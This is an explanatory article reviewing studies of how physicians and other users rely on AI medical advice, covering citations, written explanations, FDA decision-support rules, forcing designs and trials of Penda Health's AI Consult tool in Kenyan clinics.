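Software can monitor a model's reasons, but often only the patient or clinician deciding whether to follow the advice checks them. Citations and explanations are supposed to help that reader accept right answers and reject wrong ones, but they can also make wrong answers more convincing. To tell these effects apart, researchers record people's answers with and without the advice.

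### An assistant that shows its sources

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* reports the most detailed experiment on citations. The researchers built CORA, an assistant that searches dermatology sources and gives an answer with the passages it relied on. They tested it with 46 physicians working in dermatology in 21 countries. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, which gave 736 decisions.

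For each question, the physicians first chose an answer alone. They then saw CORA's answer with its cited passages and marked whether each passage supported that answer. Finally, they kept or changed their own answer. CORA used Llama 4 Scout, an open model that a clinic could run on its own computers.

| Before seeing CORA's answer | Right afterwards | Wrong afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right (521) | 498 | 23 |
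| Wrong (215) | 110 | 105 |

The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of the 46 physicians, 37 improved and one got worse. No comparison group reconsidered its answers without CORA, so some of the gain could have come from taking a second look. That effect was probably small, because all 110 corrections came on questions that CORA had answered correctly, and no physician switched to the right answer in the 44 decisions where both CORA and the physician were wrong.

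The counts also imply that CORA's answer was right in 87.5% of the decisions, so physicians would have scored about five points higher if they had copied it every time.

### Two measures of reliance

Average accuracy can hide the harm from wrong advice, so the researchers used two measures that Schemmer and colleagues had proposed. Each counts only the cases where following or ignoring the advice decides whether the final answer is right.

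- Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person adopts the advice, out of those where the person was wrong and the advice was right.
- Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which the person keeps their own answer, out of those where the person was right and the advice was wrong.

The physicians adopted correct advice in 110 of 171 cases (64.3%) and resisted wrong advice in 31 of 48 (64.6%). Ideal use would score 100% on both measures. Someone who always copied the advice would score 100% on the first and 0% on the second, and someone who always ignored it would score the reverse.

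The physicians therefore gave up a right answer 17 times when CORA disagreed with them. For the other six of the 23 overturned answers, CORA must have agreed with the physician's original right answer. Those six may have been slips or second thoughts, but wrong advice can't have caused them.

### When a citation seems to support the answer

The two rates changed greatly with the physician's opinion of the citations.

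| Behaviour | At least one citation judged supportive | No citation judged supportive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adopted right advice | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Resisted wrong advice | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

When a citation seemed to support CORA's answer, physicians barely distinguished good advice from bad. They gave up their own answer in 77% of the cases where CORA was right and they were wrong, and in 65% (15 of 23) of the cases where CORA was wrong and they were right.

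A genuine citation can mislead if it is about the right topic but doesn't answer the question. Suppose someone asks a model how to treat rosacea, a facial skin condition, in a pregnant woman. The model answers "doxycycline" and cites a guideline passage that recommends the drug for rosacea. The passage doesn't mention pregnancy, when doctors generally avoid doxycycline. A physician who had chosen a safer treatment might read the passage and switch to doxycycline.

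Still, it was reasonable to trust an answer with a supportive citation. Three physicians rated the citations for each of 192 questions. CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where most of the physicians found a supportive citation, and on 65.8% of the rest. But these percentages imply that most of the physicians found a supportive citation for 11 of CORA's 24 wrong answers, so a reader who checked the sources would have missed nearly half of the errors.

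The physicians may even have resisted too much. When a physician and CORA disagreed and one of them was right, CORA was right in 121 of 144 cases with a supportive citation and in 50 of 75 without one. A physician who cared only about average accuracy should have switched to CORA's answer in both situations. Resisting makes more sense when replacing a right answer with a wrong one does much more harm than leaving a wrong answer in place.

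The figures for resistance come from only 48 decisions. The 95% confidence intervals are wide, at 17% to 53% with a supportive citation and 79% to 100% without one, but they don't overlap, so chance is an unlikely explanation. It is harder to tell whether the citations caused the difference, because the researchers did not assign good and bad citations at random. A physician who already found CORA's answer plausible may have been more likely both to call the citation supportive and to switch. The study also had no group that saw the answers without citations. The paper cites an experiment by Ding and colleagues in which even randomly chosen citations raised people's stated trust in a model's answers. This suggests that citations themselves have an effect, although the participants weren't experts and made no medical decisions.

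### How much the sources helped each model

The researchers also compared five models with and without CORA's retrieval, on exam questions and on questions written from case reports published after the models' training ended. The table shows percentage accuracy on the case-report questions and the gain from retrieval, in percentage points, on both sets.

| Model | Case reports, without retrieval | Case reports, with retrieval | Gain, case reports | Gain, exam questions |
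| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 77.1 | 80.5 | 3.4 | 0.3 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 55.1 | 65.0 | 9.9 | 1.8 |
| Llama 4 | 51.3 | 62.2 | 10.9 | 1.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 46.5 | 64.5 | 18.0 | 3.9 |
| Gemma 3 | 37.5 | 60.2 | 22.7 | 8.6 |

Weaker models mostly gained more, as they did in Kim and colleagues' tests. The larger gains on recent cases fit the idea that retrieval helps most with material a model has not learned.

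These results cover only the questions for which the system classified its evidence as sufficient within three rounds of searching, which were 45.5% of the exam questions and 43.8% of the case-report questions. The physicians' questions also came from this favourable group. On the rest, a tool in daily use would have to decline or answer from weaker passages, and the experiment did not test how physicians would judge those responses.

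### Explanations for people without medical training

Doubts about explanations as a safeguard predate medical chatbots. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, cite two studies from 2023. In a randomised study published in *JAMA*, Jabbour and colleagues found that advice from a deliberately biased image model made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and that visual explanations of the model's output did not eliminate the harm. Umerenkov and colleagues found that explanations written by a language model made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, although the explanations contained errors.

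Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared several kinds of explanation in two experiments, reported in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* and later in *Nature Medicine*. In the first, 623 people without medical training each judged whether 12 photographs showed melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a harmless mole. An image model also made a prediction for each photograph and was right on ten of the 12. Participants saw one of four randomly assigned displays: the prediction with its confidence, a heat map of the areas that influenced it, similar images with the same diagnosis, or an explanation by GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can process images. GPT-4V had to explain the image model's prediction, so it also gave reasons for the wrong ones.

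The table shows the change in participants' accuracy, in percentage points.

| Display | Prediction right | Prediction wrong | All images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Adding a written explanation to the prediction made the gain from right predictions and the loss from wrong ones each about one and a half times as large. The explanation led people to follow the model more but didn't help them tell when they should. The evidence that it increased the loss is fairly weak, since the confidence interval for the extra loss, after statistical adjustment, ran from 0.3 to 9.3 points.

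Whether the explanation helps overall depends on how often the model is right and how much harm its errors do. The explanation raised accuracy by 4.8 points on each of the ten images the model got right and lowered it by 6.5 points on each of the two it got wrong, so average accuracy rose. If the effects stayed the same size, the average would rise with any model that was right more than about 58% of the time. But if each additional error counted four times as much as each additional right answer, the explanation would do net harm even with this fairly accurate model. A missed melanoma could easily justify that weighting, though the published averages don't separate missed melanomas from false alarms.

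Few of the explanations described a feature that wasn't in the photograph. More often, they applied a vague criterion to an unclear photograph. In one case, the image model wrongly classified an unusual but harmless mole as melanoma, and the explanation mentioned its asymmetry. When the model's prediction was wrong, written explanations also made people's confidence a less reliable sign of whether their own answers were right.

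### Explanations for physicians

In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians named the skin disease in each of 12 photographs, listing up to three possibilities. The image model was right about 79% of the time. The accuracy of the physicians' first choice rose by 25.8 percentage points when they saw only the model's prediction and by 17.7 points when they also saw a written explanation. The difference between these two gains was not statistically significant. Wrong predictions hardly affected accuracy with either display.

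Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians are resilient to wrong advice. In Zewe's MIT news article *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu suggests that clinicians check an explanation against a diagnosis they already have in mind, while other people use it to form an opinion.

This is plausible, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. The physicians' first choice was right only 11.5% of the time without help, so wrong advice had few right answers to overturn. The 153 physicians saw about 380 wrong predictions. If the same 11.5% rate applied to those images, they would have got only about 44 right unaided, or about 11 for each kind of display, and only those decisions could show whether they resisted wrong advice. CORA's physicians started from 70.8%, so they had many more right answers to lose, and some of them did lose right answers.

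The researchers also compared the physicians with 320 medical students on the same task. A larger share of the students were "deferential", meaning that they were right only when the model was right. But a physician who ignored the model would still count as deferential if they found the other images too hard. Relative self-reliance avoids this problem because it excludes people who were wrong to begin with.

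The explanations did help physicians in one way, by making their confidence match their accuracy better. The correlation between the two was 0.49, compared with 0.08 without AI. A doctor who knows when to be unsure can ask a colleague or order a test, which the experiment did not allow.

### When checking is easier than solving

An explanation is most useful when checking it takes less skill or time than solving the case. Suppose a model advises against a painkiller because of the patient's latest kidney test. Even a doctor who hadn't thought about the patient's kidneys can confirm the result in the record within seconds. But if a model says that a mole's border is irregular, someone without training can't easily check, because recognising a worrying border is much of the skill needed to diagnose it.

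Radiologists are closer to the first situation, since they can look at the scan for the feature the explanation mentions. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 US radiologists 20 published cases with scans. They randomly assigned each radiologist to work without AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with short reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

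Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate. Their accuracy was 12.2 percentage points higher than without AI (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2) and 7.2 points higher than with the plain diagnosis (0.3 to 14.2). Both they and the plain-diagnosis group followed wrong diagnoses about 30% of the time. When the model's first choice on the ranked list was wrong, physicians gave it as their own answer 63% of the time if its explanation was correct and 80% if it was not.

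Part of the advantage came from better answers. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% with the plain format, while the first item on the list was right in 65%. The advantage disappeared when Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases where the model was right in every format or wrong in every format, though this also removed cases where the advice could have made a difference. Step-by-step reasoning still came out ahead in an analysis of all the cases that adjusted for whether the model was right. The rates for wrong advice come from only four to seven cases per format. The study is therefore reasonable evidence that reasons can help specialists, but not of how much they help.

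Research in dermatology provides some support as well. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis* found that explanations raised dermatologists' balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on melanomas and on harmless moles, by 2.8 points over the same kind of help without explanations. No experiment here varied only how hard an explanation was to check, so the idea that ease of checking matters remains a hypothesis, though it fits the results.

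Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) go further in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, arguing that developers should stop having models give users reasons at all. They think text that resembles human reasoning encourages people to treat the model as an expert and defer to it. They also cite a finding that fewer than 1% of people who see Google's AI summaries click a link to check them. They report no new experiment. The melanoma results support their argument for people without training, but the radiology results are a reason not to extend it to specialists.

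### The US rule on independent review

US law relies on clinicians being able to check the software's reasons. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. A 2016 law excludes decision-support software from that category if it meets four criteria, which the agency explains in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026):

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing.
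2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, test results and guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
4. It is meant to let that professional "independently review the basis" for each recommendation, and so not rely primarily on it.

Software that advises patients fails the third criterion and counts as a device, according to the guidance text in *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript from the consultancy Innolitics. But the FDA chooses not to enforce device requirements for some software it considers low-risk.

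For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends describing in plain language how the software works, what data its developers used and how well it did in validation studies. The output should also show what is unknown about the patient, such as missing test results. Software for urgent decisions fails this criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have time for a review. The FDA therefore treats a program that decides whether to transfer a stroke patient as a device. It also warns that automation bias increases when time is short.

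The exemption matters a good deal for language models. MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that no medical device on the US market yet used generative AI in a regulated way. In August the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper asking for comments on how it should regulate such devices, but MedTech Dive noted that the paper is not new policy.

### Testing the assumption behind the rule

The physicians who reviewed CORA's answers had better conditions for review than most clinicians get. They read the cited passages with the relevant sentences highlighted, had to judge each passage, and had no patient waiting. Even so, review helped them keep their right answers mainly when the support for CORA's wrong answer looked poor. Letting clinicians review the basis for an answer therefore provides some protection, but it doesn't ensure that they rely on their own judgment.

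The CORA study was not an exact test of the rule, because the researchers hid the names of the guidelines and textbooks, which the FDA would want clinicians to see, and the physicians had no validation results. Knowing that CORA was right 87.5% of the time might have made them either more careful or more likely to defer to it.

A clinician who reviews a language model's stated reasons may not be reviewing the actual basis for its recommendation. Source passages are better in this respect because the clinician can compare the recommendation with them, however the model reached it. A list of what is unknown, which the FDA advises including, may be even more useful, because a missing fact is often easier to recognise than a flaw in an argument. None of these experiments tested such a list.

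According to the guidance, some developers may need usability tests to find out whether their software meets the fourth criterion. Those tests could measure relative self-reliance, but estimating it to within about 10 percentage points would take roughly 100 independent decisions in which the clinician starts out right and the software is wrong. Only 48 of the 736 decisions in the CORA study were of this kind, so at that rate the test would need about 1,500 decisions. A test with planted errors would need far fewer, but those errors would have to come with citations as convincing as the ones the software attaches to its own mistakes.

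## Requiring the clinician to decide or give reasons

The FDA's rule gives clinicians the chance to review the basis for a recommendation but doesn't require them to do so. A hospital can require clinicians to commit to their own assessment before they see the model's, to write a reason before they accept or override the advice, or to open and respond to every serious alert.

| Requirement | Why it might help | Main cost |
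| --- | --- | --- |
| Decide before seeing the advice | The clinician forms a judgment that the advice can't have influenced | Extra time on every case, including easy ones |
| Write a reason | People take more care over decisions they may have to defend | Typing, and stock phrases once the task becomes routine |
| Open and answer a serious alert | The alert interrupts a habit at the moment of decision | Alert fatigue, where clinicians see so many alerts that they stop reading them |

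### Deciding before seeing the advice

A cognitive forcing function makes people stop and think when they would otherwise accept an answer. The idea came from medical training, and Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos applied it to AI-assisted decisions in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked which ingredient to replace to reduce the carbohydrates. A simulated AI made suggestions, some of them wrong. One group had to choose before seeing the suggestion and could then revise their choice, another had to wait for the suggestion, and a third saw it only on request. Other participants saw the suggestion immediately, with an explanation, or had no AI.

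People followed wrong suggestions less often with the forcing designs than with explanations alone, and the benefit was larger for people who enjoy effortful thinking. But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most, so a developer who chose by user satisfaction would reject the most protective ones.

The participants were not clinicians, and their task involved meals, not patients. In medicine, answering before seeing the advice is at best a partial protection. The physicians who tested CORA had all answered alone first, and some still gave up correct answers when CORA was wrong.

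### AI as first or second opinion

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 70 US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, to see an AI's opinion either before or after giving their own. Each physician had an hour for up to six written cases based on real patients. The AI was a version of GPT-4 instructed to analyse the case independently, then compare its diagnoses with the physician's and criticise both. Graders who did not know which group a physician was in scored the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, the final diagnosis and the next steps.

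| Condition | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| Physicians with conventional resources | 75% |
| AI as second opinion | 82% |
| AI as first opinion | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The 75% comes from the second-opinion physicians' initial answers. Part of their later gain could therefore come from taking a second look, but that can't explain the first-opinion group's score.

Whether physicians saw the AI's opinion before or after committing to their own made no significant difference to the overall score, which was 3.0 percentage points higher with AI first (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). However, physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps (1.1 to 16). Committing first took an average of 57 seconds longer per case, or 92 seconds longer when the researchers excluded six physicians who had not followed the procedure.

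These results seem to contradict the case for committing first, but they have two likely explanations. One is that the physician's answers influenced the AI. Physicians in the second-opinion group pasted their answers into the chat along with the case, and the AI's supposedly independent list then included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of a sample of cases, compared with 3% in the first-opinion group. Instructing the AI to disregard the physician's answers did not prevent this. Software could avoid the problem by running the model on the case alone and hiding its answer until the physician commits.

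The other explanation is that the AI was better at these cases than the doctors, so following its advice usually helped. Suppose that a doctor and an AI disagree in 100 cases and exactly one of them is right each time. Suppose also that doctors who see the advice first adopt 90% of the right advice and 60% of the wrong advice, while those who commit to their own answer before seeing it adopt 75% of the right advice and 30% of the wrong.

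| Model right in | Correct decisions, advice first | Correct decisions, doctor first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80 of 100 disagreements | 80 | 74 |
| 50 of 100 disagreements | 65 | 72.5 |

With these invented rates, committing first gives better results only if the model is right in fewer than two-thirds of the disagreements. Everett and colleagues planted no errors, so their trial provides little evidence about protection from bad advice. A better test would plant errors, as Qazi and colleagues did in their trials, and randomise the order. Even without planted errors, the Everett trial showed some sign of harm. After physicians in the second-opinion group saw the AI's analysis, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases but fell in 12.

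### Writing a reason

The best evidence on requiring reasons comes from a trial that did not involve AI. Meeker and colleagues (*JAMA*, 2016) tested ways to stop doctors from prescribing antibiotics for colds, flu and bronchitis, which antibiotics rarely help. They randomised 47 primary care practices in Boston and Los Angeles, with 248 clinicians. In some practices, a clinician who ordered an antibiotic for one of these illnesses had to type a justification, which then appeared in the patient's record. If the clinician typed nothing, a note that no justification was given appeared instead.

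Over 18 months, inappropriate prescribing in practices that required a justification fell from 23.2% of visits to 5.2%. It also fell in the control practices, from 24.1% to 13.1%, so the requirement accounted for about 7 percentage points of the drop. The effect partly depended on keeping the requirement. Linder and colleagues found that the rate rose from 6.1% to 10.2% in the year after the requirement ended.

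The trial shows that busy doctors will change a routine decision if they have to defend it in a record that others can read. But the doctors had to give a reason for only one option, which the researchers already knew was usually wrong. Nobody knows in advance whether a language model's recommendation is wrong. If a hospital requires a reason for overriding the model, it pushes clinicians to accept the model's advice even when it is wrong. Requiring a reason for accepting the advice pushes them to reject it even when it is right.

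There appears to be no published trial of requiring clinicians to write down their reasons when a language model advises them. The closest work is *From Retrieving Information to Reasoning with AI* (Rahdari, Shaikh and colleagues, 2026), a small interview study in which 12 clinicians worked through complex cases with a model. Clinicians who could use the model as they liked mostly looked up facts or sought confirmation, often scanning a reply for one reassuring detail before moving on. Five others, who on some tasks had to write a referral note to a specialist and use it as their prompt, engaged more deeply with the reply. This makes it plausible that writing can prompt thought, but the study did not measure whether the clinicians' decisions improved.

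### Alerts in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to check the officers' notes for mistakes.

The first version, introduced in 2024, ran only when a clinician clicked a button. *A Mixed-Methods Evaluation of Clinician Experiences and Adoption Patterns* reports that clinicians used it in 21.7% of 258,106 consultations over eight months, though the share rose from 4% to 47%. The researchers warn that overconfidence can reduce the use of such a tool. Clinicians who don't suspect a mistake have little reason to ask for a check.

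The second version checks the notes automatically whenever the clinician finishes an important part. A green tick means no concern, and a yellow bell marks a moderate concern that the clinician may ignore. A red alert pops up, and the clinician must view and acknowledge it before continuing. The clinician can still leave the decision unchanged without explaining why.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) evaluated this version in 39,849 visits. Penda randomly gave half of its clinicians in 15 clinics access to the tool. Physicians then rated a sample of the records without knowing which visits had involved the tool. Visits with the tool had 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The share of visits with a treatment error was about 49% with the tool and about 57% without it.

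The raters agreed with each other only modestly, and they saw only the written record. Clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, so part of the improvement may be in the notes and not in the care. About a week later, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, which was not a significant difference. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

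### How clinicians responded to the alerts

The alerts had little effect at first, partly because the software was slow and red alerts did not always appear. Korom and colleagues measured how often visits ended with a red alert unresolved, and ran the tool invisibly for clinicians without access as a comparison. At the start, the rate was 35% to 40% in both groups.

Penda fixed the software, coached its clinicians and showed them how they ranked against their colleagues. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert then fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the others. The reduction in treatment errors was 4% in the first month, which was not statistically significant, and 13% later. Penda made several changes at about the same time, so the study can't show how much the compulsory pop-up contributed.

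Clinicians with the tool also began to trigger fewer red alerts. The share of their visits in which the first check came back red fell from 45% to 35%, while it stayed at 45% to 50% in the other group. They may have learned to avoid common mistakes, or to write down what the tool looks for. But the clinicians who left the most alerts unresolved slipped back towards the end of the study. This resembles the unequal benefit that Buçinca and colleagues found, so a compulsory alert may help the clinicians who most need it least.

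The extra checks took time, and the median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it. Penda also had to work hard to limit false alarms. In early tests, acknowledging one red alert set off another check of a half-written note, so clinicians kept getting inappropriate pop-ups. Red alerts for gaps in the patient's history were so frequent that Penda relaxed the rule.

The colours did relate to treatment errors, which physicians found in 68% of visits that ended with a red rating for treatment, 54% of those ending in yellow and 34% of those ending in green. A clinician who took the green tick as approval would still have been wrong about a third of the time.

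### The trial of patient outcomes

A later trial, which ran from April to July 2025, was designed to measure whether patients benefit. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomised 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included unresolved symptoms on return, a need for emergency care and a missed diagnosis.

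Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinicians had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinicians did not. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure with the tool were 0.77 times those without it, but the 95% confidence interval (0.55 to 1.08) included no difference. The adjustment reversed the direction of the result, probably because the two groups drew different proportions of their patients from each clinic. One clinic supplied 23% of patients in the group with the tool and 9% in the group without it. The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, so a smaller benefit remains possible.

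The records improved again. Clinicians with the tool had 1.71 times the odds of a better rating for their treatment plan. Some benefits might also take longer than 14 days to appear. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer who credits the tool with her decision to refer an infant with an abnormal heart sound. A specialist confirmed a heart defect. If she had sent the child home and he had seemed well for two weeks, the mistake would not have counted in the trial's main outcome.

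A panel of Kenyan family physicians also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and the clinicians' responses. They judged 92% of the alerts to be mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4% to be unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel judged that 72% of the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow the advice were unjustified. Because most of the advice was good, clinicians in these clinics more often erred by ignoring sound warnings than by accepting bad ones.

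The trial added no incentives to use the tool, and its description of the alerts does not specify whether clinicians still had to acknowledge the red ones. Neither Penda study compared a compulsory pop-up with the same warning in a form clinicians could ignore, so neither isolated the effect of requiring a response.

### The dispute over the clinician in the loop

All three requirements assume that a clinician "in the loop", who reviews and approves the AI's output, can catch its mistakes. In *Clinician in the loop* (*The BMJ*, May 2026), Toro-Tobon and colleagues call this a flawed solution and argue that it shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors, who already work at the limits of their time and attention. An earlier paper, *Clinicians Risk Becoming "Liability Sinks" for Artificial Intelligence*, similarly argued that clinicians may do little more than a "sense check"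 but carry the legal blame.

In the *BMJ* example, a doctor examines a lump in a patient's thyroid and thinks it is a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as probable cancer. If the doctor accepts the tool's output, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. A doctor who overrides the tool must document and justify the decision, and may be liable if the tool was right.

This imbalance can change decisions even when the doctor's judgment is sound. Let *p* be the doctor's estimate of the chance that the tool is right, and suppose that following wrong advice and rejecting right advice each do one unit of harm. The expected harm is 1 − *p* from accepting and *p* from overriding, so the doctor should override whenever *p* is below 50%. Now suppose that the paperwork and legal risk of overriding weigh as much with the doctor as 0.2 units of harm. The doctor will then override only if

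*p* + 0.2 < 1 − *p*

which means that *p* must be below 40%. Advice that the doctor considers 45% likely to be right, and therefore probably wrong, goes through.

If clinicians had to give an equally burdensome reason for accepting advice, the two burdens would cancel out and the threshold would return to 50%. But AI Consult produced about 7.5 responses per visit in the 2025 study. If each one required a written reason that took 20 seconds, clinicians would spend about two and a half minutes per visit writing reasons. Limiting the requirement to red alerts would take far less time.

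Penda's records also give some indication of how well clinicians filter out bad advice. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues (2026) had physicians review 1,469 consultations from 2024, when clinicians had to request the tool's advice. The reviewers found actively harmful recommendations in 115 of them, and 67 of those recommendations appeared in the final record, so clinicians kept out fewer than half. But the tool also helped remove all the risk in the clinician's original notes in 118 consultations, so clinicians and the tool together may still have done more good than harm.

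The result also depends on who reviews the advice. Penda's own quality team had earlier audited 100 consultations with the tool and found no unsafe advice. If the true rate had been the 7.8% that later reviewers found, the chance of finding no unsafe advice in 100 consultations would have been less than one in a thousand. The two teams probably applied different standards.

Some critics conclude that clinicians should stop checking the AI's decisions. A *JAMA* essay of August 2026, as reported by Medical Economics, argues that once AI alone is consistently better than doctors alone, having doctors correct it will probably make care worse. Everett and colleagues' scores are compatible with this, since physicians with AI did no better than AI alone. But their cases came with the history, examination and test results already written down. In the Nairobi clinic, someone had to listen to the infant's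 heart before any software could assess it. John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, said in response to the essay that medicine is more than a collection of tasks, according to EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions*.

Others want to keep clinicians involved but give them a role they can realistically perform. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) describes a proposal by a scholar named Price to give clinicians clear, limited oversight duties, with training and support. In the longer term, Price wants regulators to evaluate AI systems as tools that can work without constant supervision, because the places that need them most have the fewest clinicians.

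Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises a commentary arguing that real oversight requires clinicians to have knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and a practical ability to intervene. Penda found that timing mattered when it tested alerts that appeared only as the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back, so Penda moved the check to when the clinician finishes typing.
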